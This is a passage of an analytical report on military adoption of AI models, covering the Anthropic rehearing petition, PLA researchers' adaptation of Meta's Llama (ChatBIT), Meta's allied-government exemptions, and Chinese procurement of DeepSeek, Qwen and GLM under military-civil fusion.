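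That could affect other suppliers. If "deny" means only to decline to allow something, the filters that OpenAI says it controls could deny the Pentagon more directly than Anthropic's contract did. OpenAI's main protection is that the Pentagon accepted its terms, and the Pentagon could later change its mind.

The two courts' rulings on what counts as a supply-chain risk can both stand because they interpret different laws. The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech, because the courts looked at the same events and disagreed about why the government acted. In practice, the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but it could not bar contractors from using Claude for other business.

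### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with Lin's.

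*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Courts disagree about how much weight to give such explanations, so this argument alone may not persuade the full court.

The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. If the court refuses, Anthropic could still ask the Supreme Court to hear an appeal. If it agrees and Anthropic wins, the company would regain the right to compete for Pentagon work, but the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude or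 accept either restriction.

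## Meta's Llama: an open model adapted in China and offered to the Pentagon

Meta, the US company that owns Facebook, began sharing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, under terms that ban military use. In June 2024 six Chinese authors, two of them from the PLA's leading research academy, published a paper on a military chatbot they had made from one of these models. Reuters covered the paper on 1 November. Within days, Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

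### ChatBIT

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) call their model ChatBIT in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*. Three of the six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University, and two at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's research body. The paper appeared in a journal belonging to the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, but its only listed grant came from Beijing's natural science foundation, a civilian funder.

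The researchers wanted a model for open-source intelligence, which is gathered from public material such as news reports and official documents. They argued that existing language models made up too many facts to be useful for this. They collected about 100,000 records of dialogue on military subjects from the internet and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights.

Fine-tuning on this scale takes few resources. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, cites the ChatBIT paper when describing low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones alongside them. A typical table of weights in LLaMA-13B has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. LoRA can adjust it with two thin tables, 5,120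 by 8 and 8 by 5,120, which multiply together to give a table of the original shape. The thin tables hold about 82,000 numbers in total, or 0.3% as many. Whoever does the training chooses the width, which is 8 in this example.

The paper compares ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned version of LLaMA-13B, on questions about military knowledge. It uses BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer.

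| Measure | What it counts | ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| **BLEU** | Short sequences of words in the answer that also appear in the reference | 2.39 points |
| **ROUGE-1** | Single words in common | 3.21 points |
| **ROUGE-2** | Pairs of neighbouring words in common | 2.26 points |
| **ROUGE-L** | The longest series of words in the same order, allowing gaps | 1.59 points |

The paper's abstract reports how far ChatBIT led but not the scores. Both measures usually run from 0 to 100, and a two-point lead means more over a score of 5 than over a score of 40.

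These measures do not test accuracy, although Zhang and colleagues concluded that ChatBIT provides more accurate and reliable information. If the reference answer is "The laboratory is in Maryland", the false answer "The laboratory is in Texas" matches four of the five words, while "It's just outside Washington", which could be true, matches none. A model trained on dialogues in the same style as the reference answers could also gain points for style alone.

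The paper also includes sample answers. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly, according to Cheung. The researchers chose the examples, so we cannot tell from them how often ChatBIT is right.

Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the project had achieved much. She told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) that developers use to train most models (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). But that compares fine-tuning with pre-training. Building ChatBIT did not require trillions of tokens, because Meta had already pre-trained Llama. A better comparison is with the US contractor EdgeRunner, which used 16 times as many records to fine-tune gpt-oss.

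### The "90%" figure

Some news coverage made ChatBIT sound far more capable than the paper did. The headline of *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model*, published by Tom's Hardware, said that it "allegedly performs at around 90%" of the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Reuters had instead reported that ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4.

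Cheung traces the 90% figure to a claim about Vicuna, a model that the research group LMSYS released in March 2023. LMSYS had said that Vicuna reached about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, which then ran on a weaker model than GPT-4. The test used general questions and did not include ChatBIT, and GPT-4 only graded the answers.

ChatBIT matched the wording of military reference answers more closely than Vicuna did, but it could still be worse than Vicuna at reasoning, writing code or following instructions. The 90% figure is therefore no evidence of how ChatBIT compares with GPT-4.

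### Which Llama, and which licence?

Reports also differ on which Llama model Zhang and colleagues used. It was the first-generation LLaMA-13B, which they name in their own abstract. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* also calls it Llama-13B. Pomfret and Pang wrote that it was Llama 2 13B, released in February 2023, but the model Meta released that month was the first LLaMA. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, according to Mintlify's *Llama 2 Community License*. Cheung links the base model to Llama 2 but also cites the February 2023 paper that introduced the first LLaMA.

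The two generations of Llama had different license terms. The first generation's *LLaMA License Agreement* allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited use for "military purposes" and for surveillance, including research on surveillance. Meta decided case by case who could have the model, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The weights soon leaked onto the internet, so ChatBIT's developers may never have asked Meta for access.

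Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* contains the wording Reuters quoted, which prohibits use related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The ban appears under a heading about activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm", so a user might argue that a chatbot for reading public documents poses no such risk. That argument would not have worked under the first licence, whose ban depended on the purpose of the work and so applied to the four university authors as well as the two from the academy.

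Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of the company's models was "unauthorized" and violated its acceptable use policy. ChatBIT fell under the earlier licence, but she was right that Meta had not permitted the work.

### Other Chinese adaptations

Cheung found three more projects in Chinese journals and conference papers. In the first, researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker, simulated a fighter jamming enemy radar to protect itself. Llama 2 chose the overall jamming settings, and other programs, which learn by trial and error, adjusted the tactics as the enemy manoeuvred. The second came from an institute of the arms maker NORINCO, and the third involved police in Yueqing, a city in eastern China.

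| Project | Model | What the researchers described | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatBIT** | LLaMA-13B | Answering questions for military intelligence | Tests against one other model |
| **AVIC** | Llama 2 | Planning how an aircraft jams radar | A simulation |
| **NORINCO** | Llama 2, with 70 billion weights | Controlling simulated units in military exercises | Research on the method |
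| **Yueqing police** | Llama, version not given | Summarising and sorting incident reports | Local study of the method |

The AVIC researchers reported that adding Llama 2 raised their reward scores by about 25–31%. A reward score is a numerical rating of a program's decisions in a simulation. It depends on how the researchers designed the simulation, so a 25% higher score does not mean that a real aircraft would defeat 25% more radars.

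Cheung concludes that such projects are improving China's defence capabilities, and uses the word "deployed" in a heading. The papers show only that people at military and police institutions, and at companies that supply them, were testing Llama for their own purposes. Cheung also describes the police methods as under study and the NORINCO work as exploratory. ChatBIT's developers hoped to extend it to strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions, but Reuters found nothing in their paper about whether it was in service.

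These models are not known to have helped any Chinese military operation. But armies rarely publish details of the systems they rely on, so the PLA may have used Llama outside the laboratory.

### Why Meta could not stop it

At the usual precision of two bytes per weight, LLaMA-13B takes up about 26 gigabytes, so it fits on a cheap memory stick. Meta tells users in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it cannot see what they type into a downloaded Llama model, or what the model answers, unless they send Meta that information or publish it.

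The first licence ended automatically when a user broke it, but Meta could not switch off the user's copy. Any lawsuit would have gone to a court in San Mateo County, California, which had little practical power over laboratories in Beijing. ChatBIT became public only because its developers published a paper about it, and Meta might never have learned of a group that published nothing.

### The exception for the United States and its allies

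Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the new access for US agencies and contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named 14 partner companies. Some of the work had already begun, though the timing makes the announcement look like a response to the Reuters story. Lockheed Martin had built Llama into its AI software for tasks such as writing code and analysing data. Oracle was using it to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster.

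Other work was closer to combat. Scale AI, a company that prepares data and adapts models, was fine-tuning Llama to help national security teams plan operations and identify "adversaries' vulnerabilities".

The US military benefits from the same features that helped ChatBIT's developers. Clegg's successor, Joel Kaplan, explained that a government can download Llama and run it without sending sensitive data to an outside AI provider. It can also train the model on its own secret material and put it on devices in the field. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, Kaplan (2025) reported a trial with a US Army support command that used Llama-type AI and virtual reality to speed up routine repairs.

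In late 2024 Meta extended its permission to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and European Union institutions. Kaplan wrote that Meta would consult the US government before adding more countries.

Meta made these exceptions without removing its general ban. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, for a model released in 2025, still prohibits use related to the military, warfare and espionage. On its help page, Meta invites government agencies to request permission for prohibited uses and says it will consider each request. Llama's standard terms are therefore the same for the US Army and the PLA, but the Army may use the model because Meta has separately agreed to it.

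Neither Clegg nor Kaplan announced a limit on autonomous weapons or surveillance. Both wrote that countries are responsible for using AI ethically and in line with international law. Meta could have put stricter limits in its agreements, as Anthropic did, but checking whether anyone followed them would have been just as hard.

### Did open release help a rival?

Critics of open release can argue that Meta saved the Chinese researchers a lot of work, because Meta paid for the pre-training and the researchers needed only a small dataset to adapt the model. According to The Decoder, a report commissioned by the US government had already proposed in 2024 that developers stop releasing model weights.

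Meta replied that ChatBIT was built on "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model, which it called irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Meta gave no source for that figure in the statement, which appeared in Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024).

LLaMA-13B was about 16 months old when the ChatBIT paper appeared. But research takes time to publish, so almost any model will look outdated by then, and its researchers may have been using newer ones. The AVIC and NORINCO researchers used a different version, Llama 2.

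Meta's stronger argument is that China had alternatives. Chinese companies were already releasing strong models, and those had an advantage for this work. Cheung reports that Chinese researchers found Llama weak in Chinese and lacking in military knowledge. If Meta had kept Llama closed, the researchers could have started with a Chinese model, though perhaps somewhat later. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters he did not see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar".

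But China's alternatives were partly dependent on American releases. The Decoder cited a New York Times report from that summer that Chinese companies were building rival systems partly with Western open-source tools. Llama's help to China's AI industry as a whole may therefore have mattered more than its help to ChatBIT, though it is harder to measure.

Clegg argued that the United States gains more from open release than it loses. He expected the world to settle on a common standard for open models, as it did with the Linux and Android operating systems, and wanted that standard to be American. This is a plausible reason to release civilian models widely, but it does little to address the military objection, because a rival army can use an American standard as easily as an ally can.

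Public evidence indicates that Llama gave Chinese military researchers an early and cheap starting point, but nobody has shown that it gave the PLA a capability it could not have obtained elsewhere. The case against open release would be stronger for a model well ahead of anything available in China.

### From Llama to Muse

In 2026 Meta briefly turned away from open weights when it released Muse Spark, its first new model in a year, as a closed model (*Life After Llama*). On 10 August the company released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights that can run on a home computer (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). The same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open release. He asked the US government to lower the barriers facing open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones (Reuters, *Meta launches new AI model as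 Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026).

Zuckerberg also defended distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. The Trump administration wants to stop Chinese companies from doing this with American models. Zuckerberg wrote that people should be free to "learn from anything you can observe" (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). If distillation stays legal, as he wants, keeping a model's weights secret would offer less protection, since a rival could still learn from its answers.

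On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open model with 816 billion weights (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). That is about 63 times as many as ChatBIT's base model has. It can handle images as well as text, and it runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta gave it extra safety training because the weights would be public, but fine-tuning can undo that training. According to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026), Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself.

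This weakens the reply Meta gave in 2024. Muse Spark Open came out soon after Muse Wonder, so a foreign army that downloaded it would have a current American model, though not Meta's best. Meta calls it the "most capable US" open model, a claim that does not compare it with Chinese ones.

The licences have changed too. Muse Glimmer uses Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that does not ban military use, although the hosting company Baseten also mentions a usage policy. Muse Spark Open uses a new Meta licence. The release announcement describes the licence's commercial terms as limited but does not discuss military use.

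Meta was not among the eight suppliers the Pentagon approved for its classified networks in May 2026. Three of the eight, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle, were among Clegg's original partners for Llama. They could run a Meta model for the military without Meta having a Pentagon contract, so a list of the Pentagon's suppliers would not show whose models the military uses.

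## DeepSeek, Qwen and the Chinese military

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models of the time. In *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) found that DeepSeek first appeared in Chinese military purchasing documents the following month. Military researchers in China no longer had to start from an American model such as Llama. They could download DeepSeek's models, Qwen from the internet company Alibaba, or GLM from the Beijing developer Zhipu.

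Most public evidence shows what military buyers asked for, or what researchers and suppliers said they had made. Much less of it shows what soldiers use.

### Grading the evidence

Public records of a new military system can range from a research paper to an announcement that troops are using it. The table shows how much each kind can establish.

| Record | What it establishes | Example involving a Chinese model |
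|---|---|---|
| **Research paper** | Someone studied or tested the idea | A paper from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) on DeepSeek in military command |
| **Patent filing** | An institution designed a method | Beihang University's plan for DeepSeek to help drone swarms respond to other drones |
| **Tender** | A military unit wanted to buy it | A training network for cyber operations that works with DeepSeek |
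| **Contract award** | A supplier won the work | Contracts won by private companies for tools that use DeepSeek |
| **Confirmed deployment** | Military staff use it | None that the PLA has described in detail; the nearest is a supplier's list of military customers |

Many projects never get past the early stages. A unit can cancel a tender, and a patent office does not check whether an invention works in the field. But the PLA does not publish its classified purchases, which hides some successes, so the lack of a confirmed deployment is only weak evidence that there is none.

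### What military buyers have asked for

In October 2025 The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek models, and only one that mentioned Qwen. The same month Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, reported "dozens" of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Haver had counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek by late May.

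These counts measure different things. Haver counted repeated references to the same document and included defence companies, while Reuters counted tenders from PLA bodies. The studies also overlap because the Jamestown Foundation, which published Cheung and Lau's work, gave Reuters its findings early. Adding the numbers would count some documents more than once.

The PLA's procurement portal posts about 25,000 notices a day, so a few dozen in six months would be roughly one in every 100,000. But most military purchases have nothing to do with AI, and DeepSeek was clearly the most popular choice among buyers that named a Chinese model.

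More recent work describes specific requests. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on thousands of PLA documents on AI. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises further examples that two committees of the US House of Representatives published in November 2026.

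| Date | What the buyer wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2024** | Models for a military office network, with local adaptation | GLM |
| **March 2025** | A cyber training network capable of "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek and others |
| **May 2025** | 16 Nvidia H100 chips, to model infrared and electromagnetic characteristics | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B |
| **August 2025** | Translation, document writing, analysis of flight paths and comparison of images | DeepSeek |
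| **January 2026** | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| **May 2026** | Help with writing software and building AI agents | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| **July 2026** | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |

Much of this is office work, of the kind US military staff do on GenAI.mil. Other requests are closer to combat. McFaul and Bresnick found one for a system that uses DeepSeek to control a group of unmanned vehicles, and another for DeepSeek to support propaganda and "psychological attack". Staff use the cyber training network for practice, and the House committees did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek. They cite a July 2026 notice in which the buyer also requests "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", the same phrases as in the March 2025 notice. The two notices may belong to one project, or the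 second buyer may have copied the first notice.

Three of these four requests from 2026 named Qwen alongside DeepSeek, and one of the three would accept either. This suggests some buyers see the models as interchangeable, much as the Pentagon came to see Claude and its rivals. But there are only four examples, and the committees chose them.

The May 2025 request shows how hard it is to classify a model as American or Chinese. DeepSeek's best-known model with 70 billion parameters is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers. If the laboratory meant that model, it wanted to use American chips to run an American model that a Chinese company had fine-tuned.

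In the May 2026 request, the PLA required all four model families to work on an internal network with no internet connection, where the developers could not see how the models were used.

### Papers and patents

The most detailed public plan comes from a research academy of the state-owned arms maker NORINCO. In late 2024 it applied for a patent, which it has since received, on a "military large language model" based on ChatGLM, an open-weight family from Zhipu and Tsinghua University. Haver sets out the method:

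1. The developers collect intelligence from public material, human agents, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical data on weapons.
2. They organise it into nine datasets, including intelligence reports and guides to tactics.
3. From these they produce example instructions with the expected answers, which military specialists check and extend.
4. They fine-tune ChatGLM on the examples.
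5. A separate store of current intelligence supplies recent facts to the model when someone uses it.
6. The user fills in a template that gives the model a role, an instruction, some context, the data and the form of answer required.

Training alone would not give the model information about later events, so the design needs the separate store. The academy claims that its model could help at every stage of intelligence work, from planning to evaluation. Many businesses adapt models to their own documents in much the same way, but for most armies the difficult part would be assembling the secret data.

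PLA institutes filed five more patent applications between June and December 2024 for tasks such as summarising news and processing satellite images. Some list many models, including one from the Academy of Military Science that mentions ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, three versions of Llama, ChatGLM-6B and a Qwen model, among others. Such a list may show only which models the inventors wanted the patent to cover.

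Some of the researchers' claims are hard to believe as stated. Xi'an Technological University said its DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take a team of human planners 48 hours. This implies that the planners could assess a scenario every 17 seconds for two days without a break, so the comparison cannot involve serious human planning. Reuters could not verify the claim.

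Papers that Cheung and Lau cite make similar claims about efficiency. One, from NUDT, says that DeepSeek's design cuts the energy used in training by about 40% compared with models of GPT-4's class. Another says that DeepSeek is about an eighth of GPT-4's size, small enough to run on drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or energy use, so the researchers had no reliable figures for comparison. The full R1 model has 671 billion weights, which take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. A small drone could not carry the computers needed to run it, but might be able to run one of the much smaller versions that DeepSeek also released.

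Chinese military researchers have also trained domestic systems on the answers of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). This technique, called distillation, does not require the models' weights, which neither company releases.

### Suppliers and signs of real use

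Private companies won most of the PLA contracts for DeepSeek-based tools that Cheung and Lau found. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private computer maker with clearance for classified projects. Its defence contracts, worth tens of millions of yuan (10 million yuan is about $1.4 million), are for AI hardware based mainly on Huawei chips. They show that the PLA is buying hardware to run models, but provide little evidence of how it uses them.

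The best evidence of use comes from TRS, a Chinese software company that adapted a DeepSeek model to analyse public information. According to Haver, TRS wrote in its 2024 annual report that this product's customers included "multiple defense departments", NUDT and the PLA's National Defence University. A company has reason to boast of important customers, but inventing them in an annual report would be risky. But two of the named customers are universities, and TRS did not say how much they use the product.

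Another supplier, DataExa, sells a military model called Tianji. It appears to combine several models, including ChatGLM for its intelligence chatbot, and DataExa has filed a patent application for fine-tuning Qwen on military material. According to chinatechnosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, the largest version has at least 130 billion weights and needs six Huawei chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. That is 384 gigabytes, enough for 130 billion weights at two bytes each. A headquarters could therefore run the model on a single large server with no outside connection.

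NORINCO has also unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. Communist Party officials promoted it as powered by DeepSeek, but Reuters did not report which functions DeepSeek handles. The model might only interpret orders while other software drives the vehicle. The unveiling also does not mean that the PLA has bought the P60.

A senior official at a Shenyang design institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research. His first-hand account concerns a state defence company, not troops in the field. The use he described resembles the office and engineering uses that US contractors have described for Llama.

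### The PLA's own doubts

Some of the strongest criticism of language models in Chinese military work comes from PLA authors. In November 2023, researchers at the Academy of Military Science called generative AI a double-edged sword. They warned that rivals could plant fake technical documents for the AI to pick up. They also said they lacked good training material, partly because it is hard to train a model on state secrets. In February 2024, others from the academy wrote that the limits of such models could have catastrophic consequences in command systems. In August 2024, PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, wrote that a model cannot replace up-to-date intelligence.

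DeepSeek's arrival did not end these worries. Cheung and Lau describe evaluations by defence institutes that found uneven response times, and results that were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain. The tests were often too small to support firm conclusions. PLA authors also fear that enemies could learn to manipulate an open model by studying its code.

Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy and elsewhere found that DeepSeek's V3 model was sometimes too aggressive, giving unstable or high-risk tactical advice such as assigning too many targets. DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the two are the same size, although Cheung and Lau call V3 more compact than R1 and better suited to small platforms. The experts may have tested one of DeepSeek's smaller models, in which case their finding is weak evidence about V3.

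Chinese regulators want models to conform to Communist Party ideology, and Haver warns that a model trained to do so could make intelligence analysis less objective. An analyst who asked how Taiwan's voters might react to a blockade would need an honest answer, even if it was unwelcome. Police academics in China have the opposite fear, that ChatGPT would bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work.

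These authors mostly want to limit the PLA's use of language models rather than stop it, through gradual introduction, testing and human control. The Decoder, summarising an article by three CSET researchers, also refers to a "distrustful general staff". But policy may move faster than the doubters would like. PLA Daily has long promised that AI will not replace commanders, and Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that the newspaper may no longer be able to keep that promise.

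### How military-civil fusion works

For decades, Chinese leaders have tried to connect the civilian economy with the armed forces. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of his defence policy. Under Xi, the main aim has been to bring civilian technology into the armed forces. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou note in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) that Beijing now uses the term less often in public, though its goals have not changed.

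The policy works partly through purchasing. State arms makers once had the military market almost to themselves, and many were inefficient. Since 2013 the government has introduced reforms to let other companies compete. A company that does good work on a public contract may be invited to bid for contracts that the PLA does not advertise, which can be more profitable than civilian sales. Registered military suppliers can also receive subsidies, and some companies set up in industrial parks built for military-civil fusion.

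China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities once it has ordered a mobilisation. Neither law obliges a company to develop military AI in peacetime. But a Chinese company that refused a request from the security services could not rely on an independent court for protection in the way Anthropic did in California.

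### The CSET contract study

To test how far the PLA buys AI from outside the traditional arms industry, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that it awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked some of the models' work by hand. They defined "AI-related" broadly, including drones, virtual reality and logistics systems as well as language models.

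Of the 1,560 organisations that won at least one contract, McFaul and colleagues studied the 338 that won two or more and sorted them into three groups. One group, "nontraditional vendors", is made up of companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned.

| | State-owned companies | Research institutions | Nontraditional vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of organisations** | 40 | 55 | 243 |
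| **Total value of contracts** | $242.9 million | $43.4 million | $100.8 million |
| **Average contract** | $747,340 | $161,438 | $170,048 |
| **Share of recorded bids won** | 63% | 61% | 61% |

The nontraditional vendors won 764 PLA contracts, more than either of the other groups. State-owned companies won fewer contracts, but theirs were larger on average and brought them about 63% of the money. Eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts were state-owned companies or defence-linked research institutions. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group won 90, the most of any state-owned company.

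The similar success rates do not establish that newcomers compete on equal terms, because each notice lists only the three most competitive bidders. The study therefore leaves out companies that did worse or were unable to bid. McFaul and colleagues say that newcomers still face high barriers, especially in contracts for major weapons.

The word "nontraditional" also covers some companies with close ties to the state. The top one, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts. Until 2021 it was a subsidiary of iFlytek, which helped build China's surveillance systems, and iFlytek executives were the ultimate beneficiaries of its new owners. Another, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown near Japan and Taiwan. A former state aircraft designer founded the company, and two regional governments invested in it.

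The public notices add up to $535.5 million, a small part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. More than a quarter of the notices give no value, and the study leaves out all classified purchases. The number of notices from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of about 20% (the study gives 16%).

The study is less useful on frontier models. It ends in December 2024, two months before Haver's first military documents on DeepSeek, and the seven nontraditional vendors it profiles do not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu. A later CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), examines what the PLA asked for rather than which vendors won contracts. It reports that the PLA is using Chinese language models trained on American chips.

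### Is every Chinese company available to the PLA?

Many US politicians treat any leading Chinese AI company as an arm of the state. In their joint report of November 2026, the chairmen of the two House committees compare Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment and describe the technology as developed under the Communist Party's authority (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Cheung and Lau make the milder argument that, because of military-civil fusion, it was only a matter of time before the PLA used DeepSeek.

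This view is reasonable because the law gives the state wide powers, companies cannot safely defy it in public, and military work brings subsidies and prestige. In the CSET study, universities that an Australian tracker had rated as a low security risk turned out to have PLA contracts for AI.

Other scholars find that the policy has been much less consistent in practice. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that US officials often described China's ambitions as though it had already achieved them. McFaul and colleagues say the procurement reforms have had mixed success and could not tell whether fusion policy caused the rise of the new vendors. China's technology industry was growing quickly at the same time, so many of these companies might have appeared anyway.

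The Chinese state could probably get help from any company it pressed hard enough, but there is little evidence that it has pressed them all. The PLA advertises contracts and offers incentives, which it would have less reason to do if it could order any company to help. To use open-weight models, the PLA does not need to press their developers. It used Llama without any authority over Meta, and it can use DeepSeek in the same way.

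### Download, service or active help

In public debate, people often confuse three kinds of relationship between the PLA and a developer, each of which implies a different degree of responsibility.

| Relationship | What the developer does | Public evidence for Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| **The PLA downloads a public model** | Nothing, and it may not know | Strong evidence of demand, from many tenders for models on internal networks |
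| **The PLA buys a service built on the model** | Often nothing, since another company does the work | Good, from contract awards and suppliers' own accounts |
| **The developer actively helps** | Adapts the model, advises or supplies staff | Thin, and mostly from US officials |

American companies also download Chinese models. Airbnb told the House committees that it runs customised Qwen models on computers in the United States for customer support. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both said they had not paid or signed an agreement with any Chinese developer. Alibaba may know no more about a PLA unit running Qwen on an internal network than it does about Airbnb's use of the model.

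DeepSeek may learn who the customer is if a contractor pays it for technical support or sends requests to its servers. This is less likely when the models run on the buyer's own computers, as most tenders with published details specify. TRS and DataExa could have built their products without contacting a model developer.

### What the licences allow

DeepSeek used to forbid military use of its models. Its Model License of October 2023 prohibits "military use in any way". That licence applied to the weights of V3 when DeepSeek released them in December 2024. A month later the company released R1 under the MIT licence, a common software licence with no such restriction. It put an updated V3 under the MIT licence in March 2025.

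| Model | Release | Licence | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGLM-6B** | March 2023 | Zhipu and Tsinghua's own | Prohibited |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | December 2024 | DeepSeek's own | Prohibited |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | January 2025 | MIT | No restriction |
| **Qwen3** | April 2025 | Apache 2.0 | No restriction |

A PLA unit that ran the original V3 in early 2025 would have broken the model's licence, but one that ran R1 would not have. DeepSeek changed its licence terms just before the PLA's interest grew sharply. The timing is only weak evidence that DeepSeek wanted military customers, because a standard licence also makes a model more attractive to ordinary businesses, and R1's release drew users worldwide.

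Earlier licence bans on military use do not seem to have deterred the Chinese armed forces. A PLA institute named ChatGLM-6B in a patent application in September 2024, although that model's licence had such a ban. Unlike Meta, a Chinese developer could sue in its home courts, but it would be suing its own country's army. DeepSeek probably gave up very little practical control when it dropped its ban.

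### The accusations against DeepSeek

A State Department spokesperson told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" help with Chinese military and intelligence work and would probably keep doing so. DeepSeek and the Chinese defence ministry did not reply to Reuters. The public documents do not establish that DeepSeek helped willingly, because they show only that PLA units wanted its models and that other companies sold products based on them, both of which could happen without its consent. The department may have secret evidence.

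In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China separately accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. China's foreign ministry had said in February that Beijing never requires companies to collect or store data illegally. The accusation concerns users of DeepSeek's app. If true, it is a reason for US officials to avoid the app, but it does not show that DeepSeek helps the PLA use its models.

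The committee also says that DeepSeek used smuggled or restricted Nvidia chips and took capabilities from American models. McFaul and Bresnick use a similar point to argue for tighter export controls. If China's best civilian models depend on American chips, and the PLA uses those models, the chips help the PLA indirectly. That reasoning holds even if DeepSeek has never dealt with the PLA. But it applies to nearly every capable civilian model in China, so it gives no reason to single out DeepSeek as a military company.

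### Alibaba and the Pentagon's list

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of companies that it says support China's military. Tencent, another large AI developer, was already on the list. According to *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China's military* (The Straits Times, 2026), the list includes three of China's AI champions. It now has 188 companies, including the robot maker Unitree, according to *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* (Stan, 2026).

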